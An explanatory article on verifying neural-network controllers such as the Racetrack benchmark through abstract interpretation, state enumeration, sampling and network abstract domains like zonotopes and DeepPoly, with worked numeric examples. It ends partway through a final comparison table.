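# Verifying controllers that call neural networks by reasoning about sets of execution paths

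## What is being verified, and what does it mean to reason about a set of paths?

A controller is a program that steers another system by repeatedly reading its current state, selecting an action and applying it. In many newer controllers, a trained neural network selects the action, while ordinary code prepares the network's inputs, calls it and carries out the action. Verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the system never enters a state its designers have ruled out, such as a collision. Testing is not enough, because each test covers a single run and a controller usually has far more possible runs than anyone could try.

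The starting state and every choice along the way, including chance events, together determine one run, or *execution path*. Abstract interpretation covers all the paths without following them one by one. Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out the theory in *Abstract interpretation* (1977). According to Miné's *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (2017), the aviation, car and space industries now routinely use tools based on it. Such a tool runs the program on descriptions of sets of states. Where an ordinary execution has a speed of 2, the abstract one may have "a speed between 0 and 3". If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, no path reaches one.

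### The Racetrack program

For ordinary code this is an established technique. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues extended it to programs that call neural networks in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021), and they describe their method as the first to combine an analysis of the program with an analysis of the network in this way. Their test case is Racetrack, a popular benchmark in AI research on decision making. A vehicle moves over a grid map and has to reach a goal cell without hitting an obstacle. Condensed, the program looks like this:

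```
1  state  = some cell, neither obstacle nor goal
2  result = stuck
3  for at most 50 rounds, as long as result is stuck:
4      acceleration = 0   OR   network(state)
5      state = move(state, acceleration)
6      if the vehicle hit an obstacle:   result = crash
7      otherwise, if it is on a goal:    result = goal
8  claim: result is goal
```

Line 1 leaves the start cell unspecified, so a proof must hold for every possible start cell. In practice, the team analyzed each start cell separately, which gives a map of verdicts. Line 2 records that the vehicle has so far neither crashed nor arrived. Line 3 starts the loop, which ends after 50 rounds or as soon as the result changes.

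The "OR" in line 4 is a nondeterministic choice, meaning the program doesn't specify which side runs. In each round, either the acceleration is zero or the network computes it from the current state. The choice represents a disturbance, such as a patch of slippery ground, though Christakis and colleagues say they added it to make verification harder, not to model real noise. Their implementation sets the acceleration to zero only with a small probability, but that probability is irrelevant to a safety proof, which must rule out every possible crash. Because the choice recurs in every round, the number of paths from one start cell grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

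Lines 5 to 7 move the vehicle and look at where it ended up. Line 8 is the claim to prove.

The real program is much messier, at about 400 lines of C. Its "state" holds the vehicle's position, speed, direction of travel, and distances to goals and obstacles. The move in line 5 checks the whole trajectory from the old cell to the new one for obstacles, so a fast vehicle cannot jump over a wall.

To classify the claim on line 8, we can use the distinction verification researchers draw between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and one finite run is enough to refute it (Urban 2025, *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, lecture series). "The vehicle never crashes" is a safety property. "The vehicle reaches a goal" looks like a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually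 happens. No finite run could refute a liveness property of this kind, because a vehicle that hasn't arrived after a thousand rounds might still arrive in the next one.

The limit of 50 rounds makes "reaches a goal within 50 rounds" a safety property, because a run whose result is still "stuck" after round 50 is a complete, finite counterexample. The bad event is arriving at line 8 with any result other than "goal". This is stricter than the everyday meaning of reaching the goal, since a vehicle that would have arrived in round 51 counts as a failure. An analysis that cannot prove that the result is "goal" may still prove the weaker claim that it is not "crash", which establishes crash avoidance.

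### Why neither half can be checked alone

One could analyse the controller without the network. To cover every possible behaviour, the analyser must then assume that the network may return any acceleration, which is called *havocking* the network's answer. This is logically valid but useless here, because a vehicle that may accelerate in any direction at any time may also accelerate into a wall. Christakis and colleagues tried it, and even their most precise controller analysis could not prove that the vehicle avoids crashes.

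Most research on verifying neural networks analyses the network without the controller, usually to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Some properties of the network alone still concern control. For example, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a robot whose network should not output "right" in any state with an obstacle on the robot's right.

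That property is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that the vehicle avoids crashes. A Racetrack vehicle already moving fast to the right will hit the wall on its right even if the network never again outputs an acceleration in that direction. The property is also too strong, because it covers every input, including combinations of position and speed that the vehicle never has in any run. A network that gives terrible answers only for those inputs fails the check, even though it is harmless in this program.

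The difficulty is that the controller and the system it steers determine each other's inputs. The vehicle's state determines the network's input, the network's output determines the next acceleration, and that acceleration affects the next state. Christakis and colleagues give a smaller example, a program that must keep a car below some speed. Bounding the speed requires knowing which accelerations the network can return, which in turn requires a bound on the speeds it receives. An analysis of this closed loop therefore has to pass information in both directions repeatedly.

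### The network

The network in Racetrack is a feedforward ReLU network, about the simplest kind still in wide use. Numbers pass through its layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies its inputs by constants, adds up the products and adds another constant. A function of this form is called *affine*. In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, each result then passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, x), so negative numbers become 0 and others stay the same. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) works through a tiny network with two inputs. For the input (0.2, 0.3), the first affine layer gives (0.5, −0.1), the ReLUs turn this into (0.5, 0), and the last affine layer gives (1, 0).

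Training sets the constants, after which the network is a fixed function. The Racetrack network has four fully connected layers, with 14 inputs, 64 neurons (single computed values) in each hidden layer, and nine outputs. The outputs are confidence values for the possible accelerations, and the controller normally applies the acceleration with the highest value.

Evaluating the network on a single input takes only simple arithmetic. When the analysis covers a set of inputs, it has to treat each ReLU like an if-statement, because some inputs may give a negative number at that neuron and others a positive one. With many neurons, the combinations of these cases multiply. However, a feedforward network contains no loops, and the only loop in Racetrack is the controller's own.

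### From single states to sets of states

A *concrete state* gives every variable a value. An *abstract state* describes the variables, separately or together, in a way that many concrete states may fit. An *abstract domain* is a kind of description along with the rules for computing with it. The interval domain, the easiest to picture, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Convex polyhedra also record linear relations between variables, which makes them more precise but requires more computation.

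Singh and colleagues illustrate intervals with two neurons. Suppose the only possible concrete states are (0, 1) and (3, −9). The tightest intervals that cover both are [0, 3] for the first neuron and [−9, 1] for the second. The *concretization* of an abstract state, such as this pair of intervals, is the set of all concrete states that fit it, written γ. Here it contains the two possible states and infinitely many impossible ones, such as (1, 0). A set that contains every possible state and some impossible ones is called an *over-approximation*.

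Next, the analyser needs a way to execute commands on abstract states. For each command it has a *transfer function*, a rule that turns the abstract state before the command into the one after it. For a ReLU on intervals the rule is to apply max(0, x) to both bounds, so [−9, 1] becomes [0, 1]. The one thing that a transfer function must never do is lose a real possibility. Write F for what the command really does to a set of concrete states, and T for the transfer function. Then T is *sound* if, for every abstract state d,

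F(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(T(d)).

A transfer function T is sound if, for every abstract state d, running the command on any concrete state that fits d produces only states that fit T(d). Any sequence of sound transfer functions is also sound, so an analyser can work through a program one command at a time and the final result will still be sound.

Precision does not carry over in the same way, even when each transfer function is as precise as intervals allow. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and a program sets y = x and then z = x − y. The analyser computes [0, 1] for y and then subtracts one interval from the other to get [−1, 1] for z, although z is 0 in every actual run. It misses this because the abstract state does not record that x and y are equal.

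Urban compares sound approximation to rounding up prices. Items at 9.95, 35.85, 24.95 and 4.85 euros become 10, 40, 25 and 5, for a total of 80, so a customer with 80 euros can certainly pay. A customer with 78 euros can't tell from the rounded total whether they have enough, even though the true bill is 75.60.

The analyser needs two more operations to handle branches. The first uses the branch's test to narrow the abstract state. If x is a whole number in [0, 100], then inside a branch that requires x < 100 it lies in [0, 99]. The second applies where two branches meet again. There the analyser can form their *join*, an abstract state that covers both. On line 4 of Racetrack, one branch sets the acceleration to 0. Suppose that accelerations are numbered and the network's branch gives number 2. The interval join is then [0, 2], which includes 1, although neither branch produced it.

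The join loses information, but it makes the method practical. It combines two groups of paths into one abstract state, so the analyser runs the rest of the program once instead of once for each group. If the analyser does this in every round of the loop, the number of abstract states stays the same even though the number of paths can double each time. Here, "reasoning about a set of paths" means keeping only a description that covers the states on all the paths, without recording which path led to which state.

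### A loop, with numbers

Loops raise a further problem, since the same command now has to be run on larger and larger sets. Miné explains it with a program that counts two variables upwards:

```
A = 0; B = 0
while A < 100:
    A = A + 1
    B = B + 1
```

The analyser must find one abstract state that covers every visit to the top of the loop, just before the test. It starts with A and B both in [0, 0]. It runs the loop body on that state, which gives [1, 1] for each, and joins the result with the previous state. It then repeats this from the joined state.

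| Pass | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| … | … | … |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 101] |
| 103 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] |

From pass 101 on, A no longer changes. The test cuts [0, 100] down to [0, 99], the body turns that into [1, 100], and the join with the starting value gives [0, 100] again. A state that another pass leaves unchanged is a *fixpoint*, and the analyser can stop there. *A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) gives a slightly weaker condition that also suffices. The set must contain the starting states, and every step from a state in the set must end in the set. Any such set contains every reachable state, because runs start inside it and no step leads out.

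No test mentions B, so nothing in the interval domain stops its upper bound, which keeps rising forever. Even A takes 101 passes, which is a lot of work for a very small loop.

The standard remedy is *widening*, which deliberately overestimates the interval. The analyser compares the old interval with the new one. If the upper bound has risen, the analyser replaces it with +∞, and if the lower bound has fallen, it replaces it with −∞. Unchanged bounds stay as they are. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives the rule in this form. In the example, the step from [0, 0] to [0, 1] triggers widening, and both variables go to [0, +∞). Another pass gives [0, 100] for A and [0, +∞) for B. Both lie inside the intervals the analyser already has, so it can safely stop after a handful of passes.

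The analyser can then undo part of the overshoot in a second phase called *narrowing*. The last pass produced [0, 100] for A, which is still a correct bound, so the analyser may keep this smaller interval. Narrowing does nothing for B, and it can fail on loops where one would expect a tighter bound. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Linear Constraints* (2008) contains a small loop whose counter never exceeds 19, but the usual widening gives [0, +∞) and narrowing does not shrink it.

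After the loop, the analyser combines [0, 100] with the exit condition A ≥ 100 and finds that A is exactly 100. For B, it finds only that the value is 0 or more. In every real run B is also 100, because the two variables are always equal. Intervals can't express this equality because they bound each variable separately, but polyhedra can.

### Three outcomes

Suppose the program ends with a claim about A or B. Let P be the set of states that can occur at that point, A♯ the set the analyser has computed, and S the set of states in which the claim is true. Soundness guarantees that P lies inside A♯. The analyser can check whether A♯ lies inside S.

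For the claim "A = 100" it does. Then P lies inside S as well, and the program is proved safe.

The analyser does not prove the claim "B ≤ 99", because the interval it computes for B extends to infinity. B actually ends at 100, so the failure to prove the claim reflects a real violation.

The check also fails for the claim "B ≤ 100", with the same interval, even though this claim is true in every run. The failure comes entirely from states that the over-approximation added, so it is a *false alarm*. The analyser gives the same answer in the last two cases, so Miné calls an unproved result inconclusive, and someone has to investigate the alarm or repeat the analysis with a more precise domain. The fourth combination, a reported proof for a dangerous program, cannot occur if the analysis is sound.

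Besides lost relations, false alarms can also arise because an interval cannot have a gap in it. Another of Miné's examples takes a number x between −10 and 10, checks that it is not 0, and then divides by its absolute value. The division is safe, but the smallest interval containing the remaining values of x is still [−10, 10]. The absolute value therefore gets the interval [0, 10], and the analyser warns of a division by zero. The same problem could cause a false collision warning on a racetrack. If the vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the smallest interval that covers both positions also contains the obstacle.

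An analysis is *complete* if it never raises a false alarm, and so proves every safe program safe. No fully automatic method can be both sound and complete for programs in general, because Rice proved in 1953 that no such method can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do. Miné, following Cousot and Cousot, therefore classifies verification methods by what they give up. Proof assistants need a person to guide the proof. Model checkers handle only certain models, or only a finite part of a program's executions. Abstract interpretation is automatic and covers all executions, but it can raise false alarms.

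In principle, brute force could settle every question about Racetrack's loop, which runs for at most 50 rounds over a finite map, so Rice's theorem is not quite the obstacle here. Singh and colleagues note that robustness of a feedforward ReLU network is also decidable, and Albarghouthi devotes a third of the book to complete methods for such questions. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The reason to over-approximate both halves of the program is that exact analysis can take too much computation.

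Christakis and colleagues show their results as coloured maps. A start cell is green if the analyser proved that the vehicle reaches a goal from there. It is blue if the analyser ruled out a crash but could not rule out that the vehicle is still stuck after 50 rounds, and red if it could not rule out a crash. A vehicle starting in a red cell may really be able to hit a wall, or it may never hit one and the over-approximation was too coarse to show this.

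## Why does checking every path fail, and when does enumeration still work?

*Path enumeration* means trying every path from a start cell. If a computer could do this, there would be no false alarms, because a red cell would always mean that a crash is possible. Enumeration is trivial in Racetrack without disturbances, since each start cell has exactly one path, but disturbances quickly increase the number of paths.

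### Counting the paths

Christakis and colleagues built two kinds of disturbance into their Racetrack variants. The first is the choice on line 4 of the program above. It allows up to two continuations in every round, so a single start cell can lead to as many as 2^50 (about 10^15) paths over 50 rounds.

The second disturbance affects the network's output. The controller may take any acceleration whose confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.25, instead of always taking the one with the highest confidence. The nine confidence values add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.25. The number of paths can therefore reach 3^50, about 7 × 10^23.

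*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of 1 to 4 milliseconds per call to a similar network. Even a search that runs the shared beginning of two paths only once needs about one call per path. At 1 millisecond each, 2^50 calls take about 36,000 years.

These counts are upper limits, because a run ends as soon as the vehicle crashes or arrives, and the program switches off the first disturbance near obstacles. If every run ended within 20 rounds, the first disturbance would leave about a million paths, which a computer can easily check. The problem is the growth rate, since each extra round with a choice doubles or triples the work.

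### Many paths, few states

Christakis and colleagues call path enumeration intractable, which is true for anything near 50 rounds of real choices. In Racetrack, however, many paths lead to the same state, so the number of reachable *states* does not grow exponentially with the number of rounds, contrary to what they write.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose a vehicle starts at rest on an endless straight track, and the network always raises the speed by 1. In each round the disturbance may cancel that increase, and then the vehicle moves forward by its current speed. If it accelerates only in rounds 1 and 4, its speeds are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so it ends at position 5 with speed 2. If it accelerates only in rounds 2 and 3, its speeds are 0, 1, 2 and 2, and it again ends at position 5 with speed 2. From there on the two paths have the same possible futures, so checking both is wasted effort.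 After four rounds this is the only such pair, but the effect soon becomes enormous:

| Rounds | Paths | Different final states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 20,876 |

After k rounds the speed is at most k and the position at most k(k + 1)/2, so the number of combinations of speed and position grows no faster than a power of k. The same argument holds for a second dimension and a more sophisticated network, but with a different power.

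*State enumeration* takes advantage of this. The search keeps a record of every state it has found. It takes one state at a time, computes all the states that can follow it, and adds only the new ones to the record, so it never explores the same state twice. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats the step from paths to states as a first abstraction, which discards the order in which states occurred. Discarding the order doesn't change the answer to whether a program can reach a certain state, such as a crash. State enumeration raises no false alarms, because merging identical states, unlike an interval join, can't add impossible states.

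A finite map also limits the number of states. The smallest map in the experiments measures 12 × 35 cells, or 420. If, for illustration, the speed in each direction were an integer from −5 to 5, there would be 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of speeds and at most 420 × 121 = 50,820 states. The network also receives distances to walls and goals, but these follow from the position, so they add no states.

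The assumed speed limit is close to the real one. In the version of Racetrack that Gros and colleagues describe, the vehicle starts at rest and changes its speed in each direction by at most 1 per round. To reach a speed of 8, it must cover at least 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 cells, but the map is only 35 cells long, so its speed along the map is at most 7. The same reasoning limits its speed across the 12-cell width to 4. Counting both directions of travel, there are 9 × 15 combinations of speeds for each of the map's 420 cells, or at most 56,700 states.

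At 1 millisecond per network call, a search through 50,820 states spends less than a minute on the network. This is enough to find every possible crash. To check that the vehicle always arrives within 50 rounds, the search must also record the round in which it reaches each state. That makes about 2.5 million combinations of state and round, but requires no additional network calls, since the network's output does not depend on the round. The search also does not require analysing the network's internals, because it only runs the network on one concrete state at a time.

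Gros and colleagues give practical evidence that this works. They used the exhaustive model checker mcsta to compute the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal on a 30 × 33 map where accelerations fail half the time. This is harder than checking one trained network, because all nine accelerations remain available in every state. They report models with millions of states for this map, and almost 150 million when they made the grid five times finer in each direction. These totals are well above the number of combinations of position and speed, probably because their model uses several intermediate states to check a single move for collisions.

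A search can save further work by building only the states that the trained network leads to. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes COOL-MC, a tool that builds them step by step during the search.

The Racetrack benchmark is more useful as a trial run for controllers whose states nobody can list, because its size does not by itself make abstract interpretation necessary. Christakis and colleagues analyse the C program directly, whereas Gros and colleagues check a separate model of the game, written in the modelling language JANI. Urban and Miné point out that a model checker's guarantee covers only the model, and that it is difficult to write a model that is both faithful and easy to check.

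### Where state enumeration stops working

State enumeration depends on different paths reaching exactly the same state. If speeds are real numbers and a disturbance reduces them by a few percent, two paths may end at speeds that differ only in a late decimal place, and the search has to treat these as different states. The number of states can then grow about as fast as the number of paths. Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is still finite, but four 32-bit variables have up to 2^128 combinations.

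A search cannot check every path one by one if there are infinitely many starting states. For example, if a car may start anywhere between 10 and 11 metres from a wall, the search cannot try every starting distance. Dividing the interval into small pieces does not help by itself, because each piece still contains infinitely many states. A proof has to cover all the states in a piece together, which again requires reasoning about sets.

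Adding variables can make enumeration impractical even when every variable is a whole number. In the illustration above, a second vehicle with its own position and speed raises the maximum number of states from 50,820 to 50,820², or about 2.6 billion. A third raises it to about 10^14. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) identify this kind of exhaustive search as the obstacle to verifying realistic physical systems controlled by neural networks.

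### Branching inside the network

When there are too many states to list, the analysis has to put whole sets of inputs through the network, and every ReLU can add a branch. A ReLU is *on* when it passes its input through and *off* when it returns 0. The networks of Gros and colleagues have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^128 on-off patterns, about 3 × 10^38. Many of these patterns never occur, but working out which ones do is part of the difficulty.

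Once the activation pattern is fixed, each ReLU either outputs 0 or copies its input, so the whole network is affine. Checking whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output then means solving a system of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size).

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) use this observation to show that the general question is in NP, the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" instance in polynomial time. They use the on-off pattern as the proposed solution. This closes a gap in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, which used the input itself without showing that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits.

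They also repaired the proof that the question is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It works by turning the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network can compute "not x" as 1 − x, and "x or y or z" as

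1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z).

The result is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. Adding up the results for all clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses, so the final check is whether this sum equals the length of the list.

The inputs are real numbers, so a solver might still satisfy the clauses with a value such as 0.5. To prevent this, the network also computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for each input x and some small ε, and the specification requires the result to be ε. That happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

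A verifier that answered every such question in polynomial time would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and as hard as everything else in NP. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for this hardness, so making the network shallower does not remove it. However, the question takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, because that also bounds the number of patterns.

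Whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm is still unknown. Even if none does, it does not follow that verification needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT needs exponential time, used to justify that conclusion, but OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n measures the size of the 3-SAT problem. This grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

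NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. In practice, complete verifiers often avoid checking most activation patterns by using branch and bound, which splits a ReLU into its two cases only where needed.

Running the network in a loop can make verification harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a very simple closed loop, in which a ReLU network's output becomes its next input. The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, no layer has more than four neurons, and there are no disturbances. The problem is to decide whether some starting state in a given box reaches a given target box within T steps. If T is written as a row of T marks, so that the input grows with T, the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, a short input can specify an extremely long run. The problem is then complete for NEXP, a larger class than NP, and no polynomial-time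 algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Four numbers are enough because a single real number can hold an endless string of digits. Bournez and colleagues encode the memory of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) in these digits and construct a network that carries out the machine's computation when applied repeatedly. Most points in the starting box do not encode valid memory, so the network uses the fourth number to permanently mark a run once it reads an invalid digit. The undecidable case cannot arise in Racetrack because it is limited to 50 rounds, and a trained controller is unlikely to resemble a network built to imitate a computer. But the result means that no general method can give an exact answer for every continuous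 closed loop.

### Following paths with symbols and formulas

Some exact methods can handle infinitely many starting states without listing them. *Symbolic execution* runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, for example with x as the starting position. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. Each path covers every starting state that satisfies all its conditions, and a solver looks for one that ends in a crash.

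The tool proves the program safe if it finishes every path and finds no crash, but if it stops early, it can rule out crashes only on the paths it finished. In Racetrack, it would have to check every combination of disturbances and also fork inside each network call, at every ReLU that the conditions so far don't determine to be active or inactive.

*Bounded model checking* puts all runs up to a chosen length into one logical formula. The tool writes out the loop body once per round and adds the condition that an error occurs. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a real failing run, and if none exist, no run up to that length fails. Urban and Miné stress that this cannot normally prove a program safe, because an error may occur after the chosen length. Racetrack is an exception. Its loop never runs for more than 50 rounds, so a formula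 for 50 rounds would cover every run.

The difficulty is the size of that formula. With 128 ReLUs per network, it contains 50 × 128 = 6,400 ReLUs and 50 copies of the code that moves the vehicle. Christakis and colleagues say bounded model checking is intractable here because of the 50 rounds. That is plausible, but the number of paths alone does not establish it, because a modern solver can often rule out a huge number of combinations at once when it finds a contradiction. An experiment would be needed to show how well this works on Racetrack.

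### Sampling

Gros and colleagues avoid both kinds of explosion by giving up the proof. In their *deep statistical model checking*, a tool simulates random runs, calls the network whenever it needs an action, and counts how many runs crash or reach the goal. The tool only evaluates the network, so the network can be a black box. The counts give an estimated probability with a statistical guarantee. In their experiments, the estimate had to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence.

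The number of runs this takes does not depend on how many paths exist. For an error ε and a permitted failure rate κ, a standard bound that their tool offers gives

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, about 18,400 runs are enough, whether the program has a thousand paths or 10^23. On the finer grids, with up to almost 150 million states, Gros and colleagues found that the number of runs per start cell hardly rose, while computing time per cell grew linearly with the size of the map. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the network. Poor networks soon crash and good ones reliably reach the goal, so both are quick to assess, while half-trained networks take the most runs.

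Sampling also estimates how likely a controller is to crash, which a plain safety proof does not. With accelerations failing 20% of the time, the best networks mostly had crash probabilities below 0.1 on the smallest map, but above 0.5 on significant parts of the two larger ones. Plotting these estimates on the maps also revealed a training fault that the training curves had not shown. A network trained only from the starting line of a ring-shaped track had learned one of the two routes and ignored the other part of the ring.

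The method extends to continuous systems, where Zarei and colleagues used a similar form of sampling. However, sampling can miss rare events, which a safety proof has to exclude. Suppose a vehicle crashes only if its acceleration fails in ten particular rounds in a row. At a failure rate of 20%, this happens about once in ten million runs, so a sample of 18,400 will almost certainly contain no crash. The estimate of zero is within the error bound of 0.01, but the crash is still possible, so a sound analyser must not colour that start cell green.

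## How does a set of inputs pass through the network?

A safety proof needs bounds on the network's outputs for every state in a set, and sampling tests only some of them. A feedforward ReLU network performs only two kinds of operation, affine steps and ReLUs, so an analyser needs two transfer functions to run it on an abstract state. Interval propagation, symbolic propagation, zonotopes and DeepPoly each supply both functions. They differ mainly in how much they record about dependencies between neurons.

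All four first check the lower bound l and the upper bound u of the number z that enters a ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on for the whole set, and if u ≤ 0, it is off for the whole set. The difficult case is an *uncertain* ReLU, where l < 0 < u and the ReLU is on for some inputs in the set and off for others.

A tiny network is enough to show the differences. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

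y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For any x, at most one of the two terms is above 0, so y is the absolute value of x, and its true range is [0, 1].

### Intervals

For an affine step, the interval method picks the worst-case value of each input separately. To find the upper bound of 3a − 2b, it takes the largest a and the smallest b, because b has a negative coefficient. With a in [5, 10] and b in [20, 30], the result is [15 − 60, 30 − 40] = [−45, −10]. For a ReLU, it applies max(0, z) to both bounds.

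In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU gets the interval [0, 1] and y gets [0, 2]. But y can equal 2 only if both ReLUs output 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The interval method records the range of each ReLU but not that both depend on the same x, so it does not account for the fact that one is off whenever the other is on.

Intervals have the advantage of being fast to compute with. Albarghouthi notes that adding two matrices of intervals takes only two ordinary matrix additions, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper, which a graphics processor can do in parallel.

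### Symbolic propagation

*Symbolic propagation*, also known as DeepSymbol, keeps a formula for each neuron as well as an interval. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. At an affine step, the analyser substitutes the inputs' formulas and simplifies, so terms can cancel. A ReLU that is always on keeps its input's formula, and one that is always off gets the formula 0. No linear formula fits an uncertain ReLU, so the analyser represents its output with a new variable ranging from 0 to its upper bound u.

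In one of their examples, the input x lies in [4, 6] and y lies in [3, 4]. The two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y, which lies in [17, 24], and x − y, which lies in [0, 3]. Neither value is ever negative, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. Subtracting the intervals gives [17 − 3, 24 − 0] = [14, 24]. Subtracting the formulas instead gives x + 4y, which has the exact range [16, 22].

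The benefit disappears if y lies in [4.5, 5] instead. Then x − y lies in [−1, 1.5], so its ReLU is uncertain, and the analyser replaces the ReLU's output with a new variable s in [0, 1.5]. The output 2x + 3y − s gets the range [20, 27], the same as with plain intervals. The true range is [21.5, 26].

The same thing happens in the absolute-value network. Both ReLUs are uncertain, so y becomes the sum of two new variables that each range over [0, 1], and its computed range is again [0, 2]. Symbolic propagation therefore works best when few ReLUs are uncertain. Li and colleagues found this common in robustness problems, where the input set is a very small region around one image. A controller analysis may have to send much larger sets through the network, particularly after a join.

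### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. The shared variables record dependencies between neurons. For example, if two neurons are both described by 2 + ε₁, they are always equal, and their zonotope is a line segment.

Affine steps are exact, because the analyser only has to apply them to the constants and the coefficients. For an uncertain ReLU, the rule that Albarghouthi gives encloses the bent graph of the function between two parallel lines. Their slope is λ = u/(u − l), and the output becomes

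λz + η + η·ε_new, where η = u(1 − λ)/2.

The new variable ε_new covers the gap between the lines. The term λz keeps most of the connection to the input, which a new variable alone would lose.

In the example, x is simply ε₁. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.25:

- ReLU(x) becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- ReLU(−x) becomes 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃

In the sum, ε₁ cancels, leaving 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, whose range of [0, 1] is exact. The range for each individual ReLU is looser than with intervals, because 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ can fall to −0.5, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

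Li and colleagues proved that intervals with symbolic propagation outperform plain zonotopes on fully connected networks, but their proof assumes an older zonotope rule, which replaces the output of every uncertain ReLU with the interval [0, u]. The theorem does not apply to the rule with sloping lines, so it does not contradict this result.

### DeepPoly

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), gives each neuron an interval, a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound. The linear bounds may refer to any earlier neuron. For an affine step, both bounds equal the affine formula, so the step loses no precision.

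For an uncertain ReLU, the upper bound is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is sound for every z between l and u. If z is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z is 0 or more, the ReLU outputs z, and we need z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l). Subtracting zu from both sides leaves −zl ≤ −ul, which holds because −l is positive and z ≤ u.

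Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. DeepPoly uses either λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower bounds, so its lower bound is z if u > −l and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). They add up to 1 because x cancels. The lower bounds are both 0, so DeepPoly also computes the exact range [0, 1].

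In a deeper network, the analyser gets such cancellations by *back-substitution*. It starts from the linear bound of a neuron and replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's own bound, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. Singh, Gehr and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1]. One neuron in its second hidden layer adds up ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each of these ReLUs lies in [0, 2], so adding the intervals gives an upper bound of 4. Back-substitution gives

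(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2, so even DeepPoly overestimates here.

Back-substitution takes more computation than any other part of the method. For one neuron, the work grows with n²L, where L is the number of layers and n is the number of neurons in the largest layer. For the whole network, it grows with about n³L². Four layers of 64 neurons need roughly four million basic steps, which is very little for a computer. In larger networks, the analyser can stop substituting after a few layers and use the intervals it has stored there, which is faster but less precise.

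DeepPoly could be more precise if it kept both lower lines, 0 and z, for each uncertain ReLU. But then a sum of p such ReLUs would have 2^p lower bounds, one for each combination. General convex polyhedra have the same exponential growth, which is why they are impractical for large networks.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues describe DeepPoly as more precise than earlier methods, but this does not hold for every single bound. Suppose x lies in [−1, 3] in the absolute-value network. The four methods then give these results:

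| Method | x in [−1, 1] | x in [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| Symbolic propagation | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 3] |
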